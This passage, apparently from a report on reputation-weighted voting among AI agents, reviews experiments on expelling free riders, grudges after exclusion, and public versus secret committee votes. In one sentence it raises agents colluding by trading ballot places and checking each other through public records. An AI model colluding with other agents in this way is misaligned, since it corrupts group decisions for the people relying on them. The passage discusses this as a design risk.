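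In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) analyse a market where a better reputation brings an agent more business. In each round, an agent can earn an honest fee or steal part of what customers have entrusted to it and continue with a damaged reputation. They calculate that stealing is profitable in fewer situations if the agent has to start again with almost no reputation than if it keeps its name and long history with a lower score. A new identity is therefore a punishment only when newcomers start with a reputation near the bottom.

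A good reputation can also make cheating more tempting, because it gives the agent more to steal. When reputations change very slowly and there is no deposit to lose, temptation grows with reputation if

share that can be stolen > fee / (1 − discount factor)

If the fee is 6 percent and 70 percent of the money can be stolen, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 compares 0.7 from theft with 0.6 from present and future fees, so its temptation to steal grows as its reputation improves. With a discount factor of 0.95, the fees are worth 1.2, and a better reputation makes the agent more careful. Voters do not hold one another's money, but where votes are weighted by reputation, a trusted agent similarly has more influence when it casts a selfish vote.

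A low starting reputation is hard on honest newcomers, who already struggled to gain acceptance in the 2009 simulation. Johnson gives all newcomers the smallest voting weight and doesn't let them review items until they have contributed enough. This limits what one new identity can do, but software agents can create identities at almost no cost, and enough of them could outweigh the established members. Johnson therefore recommends limiting how fast anyone can create identities and charging the agents' operators to register.

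## People and online platforms with recorded votes

Simulated agents punish selfish members because someone programmed or prompted them to. Experiments with people can show whether voters choose to punish without such instructions, and how punished members react. In the expulsion experiments below, people judged one another by what they had given or taken, and used votes only to punish. Research on committees covers how people vote when others can see their votes.

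### Expelling free riders from a large group

Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005), in *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, put students into groups of 16 for 15 periods. In each period, every member received 10 experimental dollars and chose how much to contribute to a group account. Each dollar contributed paid 20 cents to every member, including the contributor. If everyone contributed everything, each member would earn 32 dollars, compared with 10 if nobody contributed. But each member could earn more by keeping their own money while still benefiting from the others' contributions.

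Members knew one another only by fixed letters. After each period, they saw what everyone had contributed in that period and the two before it, along with everyone's average so far. In the version with expulsion, they could then vote to remove any of the others. If at least half of the group voted against someone, that person spent the remaining periods in a second group, which had only 5 dollars per person and no votes.

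Without expulsion, members contributed 67 percent of their money in the first period and 8 percent in the last. When the same students then played with expulsion, they contributed 83 percent in the first period, and those still in the group contributed nearly 98 percent by the twelfth. Other students who played with expulsion from the start also contributed around 90 percent, so practice doesn't explain the difference. When those students played a second time, everyone still in the group contributed all their money from the tenth period to the thirteenth.

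The groups achieved this with few expulsions, an average of between 1.25 and 4.5 per game. Each time, they expelled either the lowest contributor or the two lowest together. The screen showed how many votes each member had received, so a few votes could serve as a warning. Members who received more votes raised their contributions more in the next period. A Borda ballot could warn agents in the same way, since an agent can see its score fall before it drops below τ.

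Contributions fell sharply in the last period, which had no vote after it. Cinyabuguma and colleagues conclude that members had contributed mainly out of fear, and that relying on the threat had kept them from learning to trust one another. Artificial agents that know when their group will disband would have the same reason to turn selfish at the end.

It is harder to explain why members voted to expel anyone. Each vote that contributed to an expulsion cost the voter 25 cents. The group also lost the expelled member's contributions, which had averaged just over $6 in the period before expulsion. Those contributions were worth about $1.20 a period to each of the other members. If all members had cared only about their own earnings and known this about one another, none would have voted to expel.

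Designers can't assume that artificial agents will be as willing to punish as people are. In Rehm's fishery, language models rejected nearly all the laws that named someone to expel. This difference matters less in a group that punishes through its ordinary votes, because members give up nothing to punish that way.

### Expulsion from a small group

A group of 16 can easily spare a member, but excluding someone from a group of six removes a sixth of its possible contributions. Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero (2005), in *Ostracism and the Provision of a Public Good*, tested whether exclusion still helps in groups this small. They put 96 students into groups of six, which played ten periods with exclusion and ten without. Half the groups started with exclusion, and the other half started without it. Each member could contribute up to ten tokens, and each contributed token paid 0.6 tokens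 to everyone in the group.

Each member could cast one vote per period, and three votes were enough to exclude someone from a full group. An excluded member still received ten tokens a period but took no further part. The researchers let members base their votes only on contributions in the current period, to prevent reputations from forming as far as possible.

Contributions declined sharply when groups could not exclude members. When they could, the members who remained soon contributed more than 80 percent of their tokens. The average was still around 70 percent if excluded members are counted as contributing nothing. The groups excluded 33 of the 96 students, about half of them in the first two periods. Average earnings rose even though the groups shrank, but the statistical evidence for this was weaker than for the rise in contributions.

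Exclusion can therefore deter free riders without a long record, at least when everyone can see the latest act and the penalty is permanent. Such a rule would also stop a mixed voter from alternating between selfish and responsible votes, since it could be excluded after its first selfish vote. But the rule doesn't allow for mistakes or give excluded voters a chance to reform.

The published version, *Ostracism and the provision of a public good* (2010), reports that exclusion raised contributions significantly except in the first and last periods. In the larger groups, by contrast, members contributed more from the start. People do not always foresee the danger of exclusion, and some may have to see someone excluded first.

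### Whether excluded members reform

Neither experiment shows whether exclusion reforms anyone. In the six-member groups, excluded members never came back. In the groups of 16, most of those expelled soon stopped contributing, but they had no reason to contribute in their second group. Each dollar contributed returned 20 cents to each member, so a group of five only broke even by contributing, and a smaller one lost money.

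*Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups* (Feinberg, Willer and Schultz, 2014) studied groups in which excluded members could return. The 216 participants contributed to a shared fund in groups of four that changed every round, as did the language models when Cross and colleagues later repeated the experiment. In one game, participants could pass on notes about one another, and in another they could also vote to exclude someone for a round.

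| | Average contribution in the first round, out of 10 | Total over six rounds, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | 4.9 | 17.5 |
| Notes only | 6.0 | 29.8 |
| Notes and exclusion | 6.8 | 42.9 |

The totals count excluded participants as contributing nothing. With notes alone, contributions started higher but declined from round to round. When participants had both notes and the power to exclude, contributions rose over the rounds and were also higher in the first round, before anyone had been excluded. The language models had needed a prompt before the power to exclude made a difference.

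People who were excluded for a round contributed 2.9 points more afterward than before, while others raised their contributions by only 0.3 points over the same period. Exclusion may account for only part of this gap. Participants mostly excluded low contributors, who had more room to improve, and some of them may just have had one unusually selfish round.

*Ostracism and Theft in Heterogeneous Groups* (Baier, Balafoutas and Jaber-Lopez, 2021) studied people who returned to the same team of four over 15 periods. Each member divided ten tokens between producing goods and stealing from the others. Two votes excluded a member for one period. Members spent an average of 5.7 tokens on theft when exclusion was impossible and 3.5 when it was possible.

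Returning members still stole more than the rest of their team, but thieves were more likely to lose their places to begin with, so it is better to compare returning members with their own past. They spent about 0.4 tokens less on theft than their earlier average would have predicted. When the researchers instead compared each period with the one two periods earlier, the estimated reduction was 1.1 tokens. This second estimate is probably too high, because it includes people whose teams had excluded them after an unusually greedy period and who would have stolen less the next time anyway. Even the lower estimate suggests that a short exclusion improves people's behaviour somewhat.

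### Grudges and stigma

Returning members also sought revenge. In their first period back, they cast an average of 1.6 votes to exclude others, compared with 0.9 among members who had not been away. When Baier and colleagues took account of how much each person had stolen and lost, the effect remained only among the less productive members, who had lower incomes and more to gain from theft.

The rest of the team also held grudges. Each earlier exclusion raised the share of possible votes against a member by about 12 percentage points, even when that member was now stealing no more than anyone else. The effect remained when the researchers compared members with similar average theft over the whole game. A previously excluded member was therefore more likely to be excluded again than someone who behaved the same way but had never been excluded.

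The agents of 2008 and 2009 always forgave an agent once its votes had become acceptable. Language models might be less forgiving because they learn from human writing. One precaution would be to record votes but not past exclusions, since an agent that reads both might count the same offence twice, once for the selfish vote and again for the punishment. A public record would also reveal some acts of revenge, because an agent taking revenge on a responsible voter has to rank it lower than its record justifies.

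The length of exclusion affects revenge too. In *Exclusion and Reintegration in a Social Dilemma*, Solda and Villeval (2020) used a game closer to a shared stock. Four people shared an account holding 20 units per active member, and each could withdraw up to 20. Each unit left in the account paid 0.4 units to every active member. After each of the 20 rounds, members saw how much each person had taken, and two votes were enough to exclude someone. Excluded members received 10 units a round and later returned to the same group.

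| Length of exclusion | Average withdrawal, out of 20 units |
|---|---|
| No exclusion possible | 16.9 |
| One round | 10.1 |
| One to three rounds, chosen by vote | 7.3 |
| Three rounds | 5.0 |

These averages cover rounds with at least three active members. Members were more likely to exclude someone who had often taken more than the group average, and when they could choose how long an exclusion lasted, they chose longer ones for such people.

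When the researchers fixed the length of exclusion, people excluded for three rounds withdrew about four units less on their return than people excluded for one. When the group chose the length, those excluded for two or three rounds instead withdrew at least three units more than those excluded for one. Solda and Villeval suggest that the people excluded for longer may have been angry or wanted to make up for lost earnings. They may also have been the most determined free riders, although the analysis controlled for how much they had taken before their exclusion.

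People who were excluded for longer also retaliated more, especially when their own group had chosen the longer penalty. A long exclusion seems to offend people more when they know the others could have picked a shorter one. The earlier calculation of how long exclusion should last considered only points, so it left out this reaction. Leaving it out may well be right for a Q-learner, which responds only to its rewards. For people, and possibly for agents that imitate them, a fixed penalty may cause less resentment than one the group chooses.

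The exclusions also offset much of their own benefit. Average earnings, including those of excluded members, were nearly the same in all four versions of the game. Baier and colleagues also found no significant difference in total earnings, and the less productive members were worse off when exclusion was possible. Frequent exclusion may protect a group's stock without making its members richer.

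### Voting to look competent

Economists who study committees have long worried that members vote differently when outsiders can see their votes. Usually the concern is that members will vote to look competent. Fehrler and Hughes (2016), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, use a model with only two voters to show how this can distort a vote.

Suppose Dana and Eli must decide whether to keep one policy, Blue, or change to another, Red. The two policies are equally likely to be right, and a change requires both votes. An expert always knows which policy is right, while a novice has a hunch that is right 60 percent of the time. Half of all committee members are experts, but only the members know who is an expert. Each member wants an outside observer to think they are an expert, and the observer eventually learns which policy was right.

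Dana is a novice who leans towards Red. Eli says he favours Blue. Because Eli may be an expert, Dana should now think there is a 73 percent chance that Blue is right.

If the discussion and the votes are secret, the observer sees only the final decision, so Dana and Eli share an interest in getting it right. They tell each other honestly how much they know and follow whoever knows more. If everything is public, Dana can't admit that she is a novice. She can't change her mind either, because an expert would never need to, so the observer would conclude that she is a novice. She therefore votes for Red even though she believes it is probably wrong, because she will still look like an expert if it turns out to be right.

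If e is the share of experts and s is the chance that a novice's hunch is right, the committee makes the wrong decision with the following probabilities.

| | Formula | With e = 0.5 and s = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Secret, whichever policy is right | (1 − e)²(1 − s) | 10% |
| Public, Blue is right | (1 − e)²(1 − s)² | 4% |
| Public, Red is right | 1 − (e + (1 − e)s)² | 36% |

Open voting therefore doubles the overall error rate in this example, from 10 to 20 percent. But it reduces the risk of a wrong change, because two people who stick to their first opinions rarely agree to change anything. A group that mainly fears rash changes could prefer open votes for this reason.

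Fehrler and Hughes tested the model in a laboratory. As expected from the model, committees made more mistakes in public than in secret. Participants were more honest in public discussions than in the model, perhaps because some of them disliked lying, but their honesty was not enough to remove the difference in mistakes.

The researchers also tried an arrangement much closer to a voting record, in which the discussion was private and only the votes were public. These committees made about as many mistakes as those that did everything in public. In theory, they should have done as well as fully secret committees, since members could share what they knew in private and then vote the same way.

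There is some evidence of similar behaviour in a real committee, the United States Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee. Fehrler and Hughes report that Hansen and colleagues analysed its transcripts and found that, after the committee became more open, discussions became more scripted and younger members began to speak more like the chairman. Younger members presumably had more to lose from a bad impression because they had more of their careers ahead of them.

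### When open votes help

Secret votes have problems of their own. *Decision making in committees* (Levy, 2007) shows that when outsiders see only the decision, members who care about their reputations lean further towards whatever the voting rule already favours. For example, if a reform needs a large majority, members vote against it more often than they otherwise would. The effect disappears when votes are public. But Levy also finds that secret votes can lead to better decisions than public ones under the right voting rule.

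Open votes can also lead able members to vote too often against the option that looked better at the start. In Levy's model, they do this because it can help them stand out.

Members in both of these models want only to look competent, so they are not selfish in the sense used here. *Public versus Secret Voting in Committees* (Mattozzi and Nakaguma, 2022) adds a private interest. Every member gains if the committee makes the right decision, but each also gains if it picks a particular option, right or wrong. Some members know which decision is right, others have no idea, and any member can abstain.

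Suppose a member knows which decision is right. That decision is worth 4 points to her, while the wrong one would bring her a private gain of 6. If her vote is decisive and secret, she votes for the wrong option. If it is instead public, and being seen to vote correctly is worth 3 points, voting correctly is worth 7 points in total, so she does. Making votes public changes her vote only if her private gain is between 4 and 7 points. With a smaller gain, she would vote correctly even in secret, and with a larger one, she would vote for the wrong option even in public.

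Public voting can lead to worse decisions when some members don't know the right answer. These members would often do best to abstain and leave the decision to those who know more. But abstaining in public makes them look ignorant, so they vote anyway, perhaps in their own interest, and may cancel out a better-informed vote. Mattozzi and Nakaguma conclude that public voting leads to better decisions than secret voting when private interests are strong, but worse ones when they are weak.

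Their experiment supported both parts of this argument. When private interests were strong, informed participants voted correctly significantly more often under public voting. When private interests were weak, uninformed participants abstained significantly more often under secret voting. However, the researchers represented reputation with a payment for correct votes, which was larger when votes were public. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to such a reward, but it did not test whether they would earn one by being seen to vote well.

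By this reasoning, votes on τ are well suited to a public record. Agents that need resources have a strong private interest, and they can easily check whether the bank is in debt, so a selfish agent usually knows what a responsible vote would be. Rankings are a harder case because an agent may know little about many of the candidates, yet the 2008 count penalises incomplete ballots. A group that publishes its ballots could let agents leave places blank so that they do not have to guess to look well informed.

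Publishing votes can also encourage corruption. Mattozzi and Nakaguma cite three earlier studies that argue public voting makes committees more vulnerable to special interests. Anyone who pays for a vote can check the public record to see whether the voter kept the bargain. Two agents that agree to give each other places on their ballots can check each other in the same way.

Another danger is conformity, which the experiments with named ballots also found in language models. To reduce it, a group can hide ballots until voting closes, as in Johnson's simulation, or control the order in which people vote. *Group Decision Making with Balanced Procedures* (Boyer-Kassem and Imbert, 2024) proposes a method for spoken votes in which the chair asks alternately for a vote on each side. As long as both sides still have volunteers, the count stays level and nobody has to speak against a majority that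 has already formed.

### Community Notes

What people may do on Community Notes, the note-rating system on X, depends on their past ratings. Under rules the platform introduced in 2022, when the system was called Birdwatch, newcomers begin by rating other people's notes and can write their own only once enough of their ratings have matched the verdicts the notes eventually received. In July 2025, X began a pilot that let AI programs write notes as well, but only people could rate them.

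This rewards agreement with the eventual outcome, so a newcomer who wants to write notes can rate only the obvious cases or guess what others will think. Unlike a simple majority vote, the system shows a note publicly only if people who have usually disagreed with one another rate it as helpful. Someone who always supports their own side will therefore often disagree with the outcome, however large that side is.

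A voting group could borrow this idea by requiring an agent to have support from voters that usually rank candidates differently. A selfish majority could then no longer approve its own members over everyone else's objections. But a selfish minority could refuse to support anyone outside the minority, and nobody would receive anything until the two sides agreed. Agents that need resources to do their work can't wait as long for agreement as raters on Community Notes, where a post without a note stays as it was.
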